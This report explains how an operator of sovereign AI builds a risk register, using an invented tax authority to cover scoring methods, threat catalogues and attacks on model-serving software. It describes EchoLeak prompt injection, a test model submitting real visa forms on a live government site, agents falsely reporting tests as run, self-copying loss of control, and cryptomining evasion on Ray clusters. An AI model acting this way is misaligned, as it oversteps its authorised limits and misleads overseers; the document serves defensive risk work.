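# Risk register for sovereign AI: cybersecurity threats, unauthorised access and model misuse

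## What sovereign AI is and what its operator must defend

Sovereign artificial intelligence (sovereign AI) is AI whose infrastructure, models, data and operation are controlled by the state or organisation that relies on it. The usual alternative is a service run by an outside company. A ministry or bank sends questions to the company's data centre and receives answers, while the company takes care of the underlying systems. The organisation that runs a sovereign system, called its operator, has to defend the underlying systems itself. It uses a risk register to keep an up-to-date record of what could go wrong and who is responsible for each risk.

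The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that sovereign AI has no consensus definition. The index behind CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* covers only government-backed projects with substantial public funding. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), also from CNAS, reports that the count had reached 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. *Sovereign AI for 6G* (2025), a paper on telecoms networks, extends the term to industries and institutions. The broader definition is more useful for security, because a hospital or tax office that runs its own model has to do much the same defensive work as a ministry.

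Hardly anyone has complete control over their AI. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides sovereignty into four pillars (data, computing power, models, and the norms that govern them), and an operator can be strong on one and weak on another. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests "AI agency" as a better name for what countries want, which is the ability to carry out their own choices. Hardware alone puts complete control out of reach for most countries. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and more than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner.

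*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers ownership, jurisdiction and access rights, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what the infrastructure is doing and to act on it. This distinction should matter most to a security team, because an operator can own all its servers and still depend on a vendor to notice a break-in.

### The forms it takes and the duties that come with them

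A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Running it to get an answer is called inference. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data, and it changes the weights. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents, the retrieval store, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input without changing the weights. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can work towards a goal through a series of actions, such as looking up a record, editing it and sending a letter.

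Sovereign systems differ in where the model runs and where it came from. An on-premises system runs on the operator's own machines in its own building, and is air-gapped if those machines have no connection to outside networks. In a sovereign cloud, a provider runs the data centre, usually inside the country, on terms that keep the data there. In Abu Dhabi, for example, Oracle operates a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia processors for government and regulated industries.

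Most governments that disclose a starting point began with a foreign open-weight model, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as a model whose weights anyone can freely download and adapt. Meta's Llama is the most common, used by 14 of the 25 projects that name their base. About 40 percent of the model projects in the CNAS index now train a national model from scratch instead. Roughly two-thirds of these home-grown models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. South Korea's A.X K1, with 519 billion, is one of the exceptions.

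Cloud companies have long published charts that divide security tasks between themselves and their customers. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, an organisation that uses only its own hardware and software is "100 percent responsible" for security. An organisation that hosts its own AI model must also supply filters against harmful inputs and outputs, which Microsoft lists as built into its managed AI platform and finished products.

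| Form | What an outside party still does | What passes to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud | Runs the building, the hardware and the separation between customers | Security of its own model, data and applications; user accounts; checks on what the provider's staff can reach |
| On-premises system | Sells the hardware and issues software patches | Doors and racks, networks, patching, monitoring, backups, response to break-ins |
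| Air-gapped system | Sells the hardware and issues patches, which cannot arrive over a network | Every on-premises duty, plus inspection of whatever staff carry in or out |
| Open-weight model, hosted locally | Trained the model and may publish its known weaknesses | Checking the downloaded file, filtering inputs and outputs, testing after fine-tuning, replacing the model if a flaw emerges |
| Nationally trained model | Little or nothing on the model side | Guarding the training data and the training machines, finding the model's weaknesses, and all the work of hosting it |

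An operator who runs an open-weight model on an air-gapped machine has both sets of duties, and the air gap creates extra work. TrendAI's *Securing Sovereign AI* points out that updates have to come in on physical media and logs cannot be sent to an outside monitoring service, so the operator needs people on site who can read the logs.

*AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, divides responsibility for an example failure among four parties. In the example, an attacker gets a customer chatbot past its safeguards, and it reveals personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for the isolation that should have limited the damage, and the application developer for the input checks and for giving the chatbot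 access to the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data and having a response plan. An operator running an open-weight model on its own machines fills the last three roles, and if it also trained the model, it shares responsibility with no outside party. CoSAI recommends naming exactly one accountable party for each component, a rule that the operator of a sovereign system has to apply among its own departments.

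### One request through a tax authority's system

The example from here on is an invented tax authority with 8,000 staff. It runs a 100-billion-parameter open-weight model on its own processors. It has fine-tuned the model on old case files, built a retrieval store over taxpayer records, and let AI agents update cases. At two bytes per parameter, which is common, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

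Suppose a case officer asks why a bakery's refund has stalled, and tells the system to move the case along.

1. The officer signs in. The login and the permissions attached to it are already worth stealing, and the authority has thousands of them.
2. The application takes the question and adds the conversation so far, along with a system prompt (standing instructions on how the model should behave). An attacker who obtains the system prompt learns something about where the safeguards are.
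3. The retrieval store returns passages from the bakery's filings. If nobody carried the permissions over from the original database, it may also return passages that this officer has no right to see.
4. The model server, the software and processors that hold the weights in memory, performs the inference. The weights are an asset twice over here, because fine-tuning can leave traces of the case files in them.
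5. The agent calls a tool to change the status of the case. It does so through a machine account, an identity with credentials that software uses in place of a person, and the case system will accept whatever that account has permission to do.
6. The logs record the question, the passages, the answer and the change. They are the main evidence if something goes wrong. They are also another copy of confidential tax data, often with weaker protection than the original.

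The fine-tuning data, the backups, the suppliers and the ordinary procedures for deciding cases are also assets, although they never appear in the path of a request. The *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026), written by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre for public bodies, lists suppliers and procedures among the assets at risk. It also singles out agents, which often hold elevated credentials and connect a model to live systems. In May 2026 CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, issued guidance on agents with five partner agencies (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the guidance warns of consequences including altered files, changed access controls and deleted audit trails. An agent that can delete the audit trail at step 5 can therefore destroy the evidence of step 6.

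Security practice sorts harm to such assets under three headings, and US law defines a cybersecurity incident largely in their terms.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. EchoLeak, a flaw discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, broke confidentiality in a way specific to AI. The attacker sent an email containing instructions for the assistant. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer an unrelated question, it could gather private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker without the victim clicking on anything.

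Integrity means that information and systems change only as they should. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, lost its integrity within 24 hours when users flooded it with racist and misogynistic messages and it began to post similar ones. A loss of integrity at the tax authority would be harder to spot. For example, a few altered records in the retrieval store could make assessments slightly wrong.

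Availability means that the system works when people need it. Language models take a lot of computing power to run, and NCSC-IE warns that without limits on use, a stream of heavy requests can exhaust the processors and stop the service. A cloud customer can often rent more capacity temporarily, but the tax authority has only the processors it bought, even in its busiest week, just before the filing deadline.

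### Attackers, and the case without one

States are the best-resourced attackers, and they can take their time. In a 2025 campaign that NCSC-IE recounts, the North Korea-aligned Lazarus Group planted malicious packages in two public software libraries, then posed as recruiters and set coding exercises that led developers to install the packages. This method could bring malicious code into a government network through a developer's own tools, without a direct attack on the network.

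Criminals mostly want money, and a tax authority pays out a great deal of it. NCSC-IE describes a hypothetical case very similar to the example here, in which a criminal exploits a flaw in the software that coordinates a tax agency's AI agents. The criminal makes the agents switch off fraud warnings and issue large numbers of refunds, and also copies taxpayer data.

Insiders already have access. Some are malicious, like the disgruntled employee in another of NCSC-IE's scenarios who alters the usage data behind an electricity grid's forecasts. Others mean no harm but paste a confidential file into an unapproved tool to finish their work. TrendAI argues that sovereign systems concentrate this risk because a small group of specialists controls the training data, the weights and the live service. That seems right for the tax authority, which may employ 8,000 people but have perhaps a dozen who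 could replace the model without anyone else noticing.

An AI system can cause a security incident without being attacked. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic, the American AI company, was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. An agent at the tax authority could similarly write to the live database if it cannot save its work to the test one.

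US agencies now call this a control incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. (Super intelligence is the term federal agencies have used for AI since September 2026.) An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker ordered it, so an agent that follows a criminal's hidden instructions does not count. The two problems need different defences. Better screening of incoming documents may stop a criminal's instructions, but it would not have helped with the visa forms.

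### Whether local control improves security

One argument for sovereign AI is that it limits who can reach the data. A system in the operator's own building is out of reach of a cloud provider's administrators and less exposed to foreign legal orders. Chatham House sees concern about such orders pushing governments towards domestic computing and open models. An air gap also blocks most remote attacks. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that organisations with open weights can evaluate a model themselves and run it wherever they need to. The Swiss canton of Ticino has already benefited from fine-tuning Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is well behind the best models in general.

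However, operators of sovereign AI may lack the staff to defend it. An NCSC-IE survey of Irish public bodies found that few have any AI-specific monitoring and many struggle to find staff who can manage AI's security risks. TrendAI expects compromises of sovereign systems to go unnoticed for longer, because their operators often lack the research capacity of the big vendors. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and security.

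The European think tank CFG observes that users can strip out an open-weight model's safety guardrails with minimal effort and that nobody can recall the weights after release. Nvidia concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. No supplier can therefore push a repair to the tax authority's copy of the model. Attackers can also download the same base model and practise attacks on it. Nationally trained models are often exposed in the same way. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the CNAS index, found that 43 of 50 government model projects had released their weights in some form or announced that they would.

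Most of these sources have a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft rents out cloud services, Nvidia makes the processors that sovereign projects buy, and TrendAI is a security vendor. NCSC-IE has no such interest, which is a reason to give its survey more weight. However, the survey covered public bodies at an early stage of adopting AI and did not distinguish those that host their own models.

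The two sides are mostly talking about different risks. Local control reduces the risks that come from the provider, such as its staff, its other customers and the laws that apply to it. It does little against a poisoned download or a careless insider, and it can worsen any risk that takes skilled people to detect, unless the operator hires those people. The tax authority would be safer with its own system only if it can patch the servers, test the model and monitor the logs about as well as the provider it turned down.

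## How a risk is written down and scored

A risk register is a table with one row for each risk. Most of the work is making each row specific enough that two readers would picture the same event. Otherwise they can't usefully discuss how likely the event is or how much harm it would do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a template for such a table. Quinn, Chua and colleagues describe its twelve fields in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025), and organisations can add or drop fields. Nothing in the template is specific to AI, so an operator can keep its AI risks in the same register as its other security risks.

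### From a worry to an entry

Suppose a director at the tax authority says, "I'm worried about hackers getting into the AI." Nobody can estimate how likely that is, because it could mean a stolen password or a stolen model, and the two would have very different consequences.

The companion volume *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) divides each risk scenario into four parts: an asset, a threat to it, a weakness that lets the threat succeed, and the consequence. The security team can get all four by questioning the director.

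- What would the hackers be after? The taxpayer records in the retrieval store.
- Who would do it, and how? A criminal who has tricked a case officer into giving away a password.
- Why would it work? The login asks for nothing beyond the password, and the retrieval store returns records from outside the officer's caseload.
- What would happen next? The criminal copies thousands of records and uses some of them to claim refunds.

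Changing one part can change the remedy. If the thief were a curious employee instead of a criminal, a stronger login would not help, so that theft needs its own row. The threat can also be an accident, a software defect or a power cut. Quinn and colleagues recommend adding a row for failures that could happen together, such as an outage that takes down both a website and its help desk.

The estimate of a risk's consequence should include later losses, or the risk will look smaller than it is. After a data breach, an organisation first pays for an investigation and for help to the victims. Fines and lost contracts may follow, and a government programme may lose its funding.

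The finished entry might look like this. All the tax authority's figures are fictional, and the amounts are in its own currency.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 7 |
| Priority | High |
| Description | A criminal with a case officer's stolen password copies taxpayer records through the AI system, because the login needs only a password and the retrieval store ignores caseloads. This leads to investigation costs, refund fraud and lawsuits. |
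| Category | Access control |
| Current likelihood | 0.3 events a year |
| Current impact | 1–20 million per event, 6.8 million on average |
| Current exposure | About 2.0 million a year |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | 0.5 million a year |
| Response description | Require a hardware key at login and restrict searches to the officer's caseload |
| Owner | Director of case operations |
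| Status | Open, hardware keys on order |

"Current" means with today's controls in place. Some organisations instead record inherent risk, which is the risk with no controls, though almost every organisation already has some. The authority could add a column for residual risk, the exposure it expects after the response, which here would be about 0.7 million a year.

The owner is accountable for the risk, even if somebody else does the daily work. The director of case operations seems a better owner than the head of IT, because restricting searches will slow down case officers and their director can decide whether that is worth it. The assumptions behind the numbers go into a separate risk detail record, along with the date of the next assessment. This keeps the register short enough for senior managers to read.

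### Deciding how much risk to take

An organisation can judge whether an exposure of 2.0 million a year is acceptable only after it sets a limit. Senior leaders first state their risk appetite, the amount and type of risk they will take to meet the organisation's objectives. Managers then turn it into narrower risk tolerances that staff can measure. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, a government agency's appetite statement requires that its most important systems be protected against known flaws. Under the matching tolerance, staff have 14 days to patch the most severe flaws.

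A tolerance can allow for some loss. In another of their examples, a university accepts the loss or theft of up to 10 percent of its students' laptops, as long as it bans sensitive data from them.

The tax authority's leaders might say they have very little appetite for the exposure of taxpayer records. Managers could turn this into a tolerance of 1 million a year in expected losses from any single risk to those records. The expected loss from the stolen-password risk is twice that limit, so the risk's owner has to choose among the four standard responses.

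Accepting the risk would mean only monitoring it, which the limit doesn't allow. Transferring it means sharing the consequences with another party, usually an insurer. Insurance could pay for lawyers and investigators, but it wouldn't restore taxpayers' trust. Organisations can also transfer risk by paying an outside company to handle sensitive data, but that would defeat the purpose of a sovereign system. The authority could avoid the risk by taking taxpayer records out of the retrieval store, but then the system could no longer explain why the bakery's refund had stalled. The remaining option is mitigation, which means adding controls that make the theft less likely or less damaging.

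Sometimes no affordable control brings a risk within the limit. The owner must then either ask the managers who set the limit to revise it or redesign the service to avoid the risk. Controls can also create risks. For example, an officer who leaves a hardware key at home is locked out of the system for the day.

Once the controls are in place, the owner needs a way to tell whether the risk is growing. A key risk indicator is a measurement used as a warning, preferably before any loss occurs. A rise in failed logins to officers' accounts could come early enough to act on, as could a rise in searches that return records from outside an officer's caseload. An audit log that reveals last month's theft comes too late. Accepted risks need indicators too, because a tolerable risk can become intolerable within months.

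### How a five-by-five matrix misranks risks

Many organisations use a five-by-five risk matrix, scoring each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. The matrix is quick to fill in, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the tax authority uses these bands.

| Score | Chance within a year | Cost if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Under 0.2 million |
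| 2 | 10–30% | 0.2–1 million |
| 3 | 30–50% | 1–5 million |
| 4 | 50–70% | 5–25 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over 25 million |

A leak of case files has a 29 percent chance of happening and would cost 24 million, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8. An outage in filing week has a 31 percent chance and would cost 1.1 million, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. The authority would therefore give priority to the outage, even though its expected loss (the chance multiplied by the cost) is about 0.34 million, roughly a twentieth of the leak's 7.0 million.

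These figures lie near the edges of their bands, which exaggerates the gap, but the order is also wrong in the middle of the bands. A 20 percent chance of losing 15 million has an expected loss of 3.0 million and scores 8, while a 40 percent chance of losing 3 million has an expected loss of 1.2 million and scores 9. This happens because the method multiplies ranks as though they were quantities. Moving from 3 to 4 on impact raises the score by a third, while the money at stake rises about fivefold.

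A single cell can also hide large differences. The one that contains the leak covers expected losses from 0.5 million to 7.5 million.

Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10 percent. The results can be worse than random when likely events tend to do little harm and unlikely ones a lot. Many security risks probably follow that pattern, since small incidents are common and disasters are rare. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, also calls matrix results arbitrary and inconsistent, but he cites earlier work for this and does not test it himself.

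The main arguments for matrices are that they cost little and that data are scarce. Quinn and colleagues accept that an inexpensive qualitative assessment may be right for some organisations if it is accurate and leads to the right fixes. Verbal ratings are also useful for a first pass and for harms that are hard to price, such as a loss of public trust. And a calculation can look more precise than the guesses behind it.

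This seems a good reason to use a matrix to separate trivial risks from alarming ones, but it is a poor reason to let the difference between a score of 8 and a score of 9 decide where to spend money. The tax authority could reasonably sort its 80 risks with a matrix, then calculate expected losses for the top dozen and any others that could cost more than 5 million.

### Scoring by frequency and loss

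The stolen-password entry used a different method, which estimates how often a loss happens and how much it costs each time. Security teams often know this method through the FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) framework.

The authority's team expects 0.3 thefts a year, or about one every three years, and is 90 percent sure that a theft would cost between 1 million and 20 million. Most thefts would be fairly cheap and a few would be ruinous, so the team models the cost with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The calculation takes four steps.

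1. The median cost is the square root of 1 × 20, or about 4.5 million. Half of all thefts would cost less than this.
2. In a bell curve, 90 percent of cases fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln(20/1) ÷ (2 × 1.645), or about 0.91.
3. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is that standard deviation. This gives 4.47 × 1.51, or about 6.8 million. The mean is higher than the median because of the few very expensive thefts.
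4. Multiplying by frequency gives 0.3 × 6.8 million, or about 2.0 million a year.

The hardware keys and caseload limits would cost 0.5 million a year and, the team believes, cut the frequency to 0.1. That would leave an exposure of about 0.7 million a year, which is within the limit of 1 million. The authority would therefore spend 0.5 million a year to prevent about 1.35 million in expected losses. A matrix cannot support this comparison, because its scores are not in money. The risk's score would also depend on whether the team enters the median cost, which gives a 6, or the mean, which gives an 8.

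The 0.3 is still a guess, but the team can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. If the controls stop two-thirds of thefts, they pay for themselves as long as the true frequency is above about 0.11 a year, or one theft every nine years. Raising the upper end of the cost range from 20 million to 40 million lifts the mean from 6.8 million to 11.9 million, so the team should probably spend more time arguing about the worst case than about the typical one.

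An annual average can mislead a finance department because few years are close to average. At this frequency, about three years in four pass without a theft, and a theft costing more than 20 million occurs roughly once in 67 years. A loss exceedance curve shows this variation better by plotting the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year. Quinn and colleagues draw one for a hypothetical organisation with about a 38 percent chance of losing $5 million or more. For the stolen-password risk, the new controls would reduce the chance of losing 5 million or more from about 13 percent to about 4 percent.

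Mistakes in the inputs are easy to make, even in official guidance. In Quinn and colleagues' example of a ransomware attack on a health system, an attack has a 70 percent chance of happening and a 30 percent chance of succeeding, so the chance of a loss is 21 percent. The loss would be between $1.3 million and $2.5 million, which makes the exposure $273,000 to $525,000. In their payroll example, however, they multiply a 60 percent chance of an attack by the $2 million cost of a successful attack and get $1.2 million, which ignores the chance that the attack fails. If only 30 percent of attacks succeeded, the exposure would be $360,000.

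Another of their examples estimates the cost of a phishing attack at $35,000 in the best case, $50,000 in the most likely case and $80,000 in the worst case. They give the most likely figure four times the weight of each of the others, which produces an average of $52,500. Their formula for the standard deviation, the worst estimate minus the best divided by six, gives $7,500. Yet the 68 percent range they print, $39,000 to $66,000, implies a standard deviation of $13,500. An operator should have a second person check the arithmetic before using the results in a budget.

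People can also learn to estimate better. The same volume recommends workshops in which small teams challenge one another's assumptions, and calibration training in which estimators say whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies within their range. Comparing old forecasts with what happened would help too, though security teams rarely do it. AI risks are harder to estimate because, as Huwyler notes, the standard databases of software flaws do not track how often models fail, so a team has few past cases to start from.

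### How 64 experts rated five AI threats

When there are few past cases to count, one option is to ask experts. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by the charity Good Ancestors, reports a survey of 64 experts in fields including AI, cybersecurity, national security and law. The survey's organisers applied the method of the UK's national risk assessment to Australia, according to their ASPI Strategist article, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

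The experts rated five threats:

- An *unreliable* agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for example by reporting security tests that it never ran.
- An *unauthorised* agent competently does something its user did not want or had no right to order.
- In *open-weight misuse*, somebody strips an open-weight model's safeguards and uses it to do harm.
- *Access to dangerous capabilities* means that a model helps people to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons that would otherwise be beyond them.
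- *Loss of control* means that a model escapes its developer's control, perhaps by copying itself.

For each threat, the experts estimated the chance that it would cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm starts at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic damage, and "significant" harm starts at 41 deaths or A$200 million. The experts separately rated how severe the harm would be if it occurred, and whether existing government measures were adequate.

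| Threat | Put the chance of moderate harm at 55% or more | Expected at least significant harm if it occurred | Rated current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts rated loss of control the least likely threat, at 10–20 percent, but its worst possible outcomes were the most severe. Of the experts, 54 percent thought it would be catastrophic, causing more than 1,000 deaths or more than A$20 billion in damage. The survey compares it to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The threat that most experts thought likely was among the mildest. Access to dangerous capabilities fell between these extremes and was the top priority overall. The experts put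 its likelihood at 40–50 percent and expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year.

An operator should not copy these percentages into its register. They describe harm to a whole country over five years, while all entries in a register need the same time frame, usually a year. A 45 percent chance over five years is about 11 percent a year if the risk stays constant. The sample is also small, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. Good Ancestors uses the results to argue for an Australian AI Act and a national AI safety institute.

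The survey is more useful as a reminder of which risks to include. Seven in ten experts expected serious harm from agents that simply perform tasks badly, a risk that a security team looking for attackers could easily leave out. At the tax authority, for example, an agent might mark a refund as checked when it has not checked it.

### Catalogues of threats

A risk register needs more than five threats. Security teams find others by going through published catalogues, which differ mainly in how they sort threats and what they leave out.

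MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit that does research for the government, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, so it will look familiar to network security teams. ATLAS is a good source for the threat part of a scenario, but Huwyler points out that it largely excludes failures without an attacker, such as a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes. An operator that used only ATLAS would probably have no row in its register for an incident like the visa applications.

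OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes lists of weaknesses. It released a new edition of its list of ten for applications built on language models in August 2026, and it has another list for agents. These lists suit developers because they describe problems developers can fix, such as an agent with more permissions than its task needs. Huwyler criticises the language-model list for neglecting other kinds of machine learning. The lists for agents and data security fill part of that gap, but they leave out much of what could go wrong with, say, a fraud-scoring model.

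OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, maps 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and those from NIST. This may be more useful to a government operator than the lists, because a team that has found a weakness can look up the matching controls and show an auditor which requirement each one meets.

NIST's catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), is the most systematic about attacks. It classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An operator of an open-weight model should assume that the attacker knows the model well. The catalogue also covers mitigations and has a glossary, which helps when two departments use the same word for different attacks. It is still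 a draft, dated 9 November 2026 and open for comments until 18 December.

Ireland's assessment is the closest to what a tax authority needs. NCSC-IE pairs six groups of assets with the main threats to each, which gives a team the first two parts of a scenario. For example, it pairs AI agents with manipulation through prompt injection or poisoned data, and with excessive agency, meaning more permissions or autonomy than the job requires. It also covers five phases of a system, from design to end of life. The last phase is easy to forget, but when the tax authority replaces its model, somebody has to find and delete every copy of the old weights and logs.

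NCSC-IE's evidence about Irish public bodies is weaker than its catalogue, because only 12 of the 77 people it invited responded to its survey. They came from eight departments and four agencies, and 11 of them were concerned about staff using unapproved AI tools. This doesn't measure how common such use is, but it gives an operator good reason to ask its own staff about it.

Huwyler's taxonomy is meant to connect threats with money. It groups 53 threats into nine domains and links each domain to types of loss, such as legal costs or damage to reputation. He sorted 133 publicly reported incidents into these domains and put 61 percent under misuse, 27 percent under unreliable outputs and 5 percent under supply chain. These shares are a weak basis for estimating likelihood. Public databases miss most internal failures, as he acknowledges, and he gives the sample period as 2019 to 2025 in one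 place and less than six months of 2025 in another.

An operator's team can use the catalogues to write the description field, but it still has to estimate the numbers, because none of the catalogues shows how often a threat will strike that operator's system.

NIST has two projects under way that match controls to AI systems, which is useful for the response fields. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general security framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026.

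The other project is a set of control overlays, which adapt NIST's large catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses. The tax authority would want the overlays for at least two of them, adapting a language model and one of the two agent uses. But when NIST renamed the project in October 2026, the latest document on its page was a January outline for a different use, predictive AI. For now, the authority will have to choose its controls from the general catalogue, using the OWASP crosswalk as a guide.

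## Attacks on the servers and software that run the model

A criminal who wants the tax authority's records or computing power may be able to get them by attacking the programs that run the model, without sending the model a question. These programs can be an easier way in because many are only a few years old and their developers assumed they would run on a private network. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an account of a flaw in Nvidia's software, ranks such weaknesses above "futuristic, AI-based attacks" as an immediate threat. Wiz has a commercial interest in this ranking because it sells protection for infrastructure, but criminals do search for this software constantly.

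### What each part offers an intruder

| Part | What it does | What an intruder gains | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Passes each request to the right model | Questions and answers in transit, and stored keys to models and tools | Leaked configuration files |
| Model server | Holds the weights and performs inference | Free use of the model, and often the power to copy or replace it | No login |
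| Job scheduler | Divides heavy work among many machines | The power to run any program on all of them | No login |
| Experiment tracker | Records fine-tuning runs and their results | Training data, credentials and model files | A console open to the network |
| Container | Packages a program and separates it from others | The whole machine, if the intruder can break out | Weak isolation |
| Processors | Do the arithmetic | Computing time, and perhaps data left in memory | Sharing between users |
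| Management controller | Lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely | Control beneath the operating system | Old firmware and default passwords |

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, calls the risks to software that runs AI models "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". For example, Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, doesn't require a login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this is safe at first because Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But if an administrator opens it to a network so that colleagues can use it, anyone who can reach the server can run its models, copy them or add new ones.

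Schedulers, trackers and workflow tools usually have a console, a web page where staff manage their work. Some workflow consoles let users enter code, so a stranger who can open the page can run programs on the machine behind it.

Unsafe handling of messages between programs can be hard to spot. A large model runs on several processors at once, and the programs that control them constantly exchange data. Much AI software is written in Python, which has a convenient message format called pickle. Pickle messages can carry instructions as well as data, and a program that unpacks an attacker's message may carry out those instructions. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a format that carries only data, and operators can reduce it by making the machines authenticate one another.

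Containers provide weak isolation because they share the operating system of the machine they run on. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it a stronger barrier.

The management controller is a small separate computer inside the server that works even when the server is off. An intruder who alters its firmware may keep control after staff wipe the disks and reinstall everything. The controller belongs on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach, but TrendAI warns that physical access to the server is still enough to modify firmware or extract the weights.

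### Ray clusters and Nvidia's container toolkit

Ray is a free job scheduler for groups of machines. It accepts jobs without a login, and a job can be any program. Ray's developers treat this as part of the design because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks. No software update removes this behaviour.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a criminal campaign that used Ray's own job system to mine cryptocurrency on other people's clusters. The attackers submitted a job to an exposed cluster, then had Ray's scheduler run it on every machine to install the mining software. To avoid notice, they set their programs to use about 60 percent of the processors, named them after routine system processes and hid their use of the graphics processors, which Ray's dashboard reported as 0 percent. They also shut down miners that other criminals had installed.

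More than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet by November 2025, up from a few thousand when Oligo Security first reported attacks on them in March 2024. The number of victims is smaller but unknown. Some of the servers are decoys run by security researchers, and Oligo confirmed only some as vulnerable or compromised, without saying how many.

Complaints to their hosting services did little to stop the attackers. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and by 10 November they were distributing the software from GitHub. When that copy came down a week later, they put up another the same day.

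The Nvidia flaw was in the company's container toolkit, which connects containers to its processors. Wiz found that a malicious container could make a privileged helper program load the attacker's code, giving the attacker control of the whole machine. In a shared cloud, the attacker could then steal other customers' data and models. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Techzine's *Critical vulnerability NVIDIAScape threatens AI ecosystem* reports that 37 percent of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. Wiz demonstrated the attack but reported no criminal use of it.

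Nvidia learned of the flaw at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025 and published its security bulletin on 15 July. Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before. A tax authority has no rival customers on its machines, but its fraud team, its fine-tuning team and a contractor may share them. If the contractor runs a container from an untrusted source, the data of all three could be at risk, whether or not the machine is visible from the internet.

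### How many model servers are open to strangers

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000, largely because researchers count different things. The highest count, from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, includes every machine seen during 293 days of scanning, even those that soon disappeared. According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 when it scanned on a single day, 10 November 2026.

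Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 public Ollama servers, but only 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions, so a visible server may not be usable. Cisco's security team found 1,139 servers in a September 2025 search. When a researcher at insecurestack repeated the search in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the count was more than 25,000, although part of the rise probably came from improvements in the search engine. These figures are too inconsistent to show a trend for Ollama. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) reports that exposure of AI-related infrastructure in general rose 63 percent in nine months.

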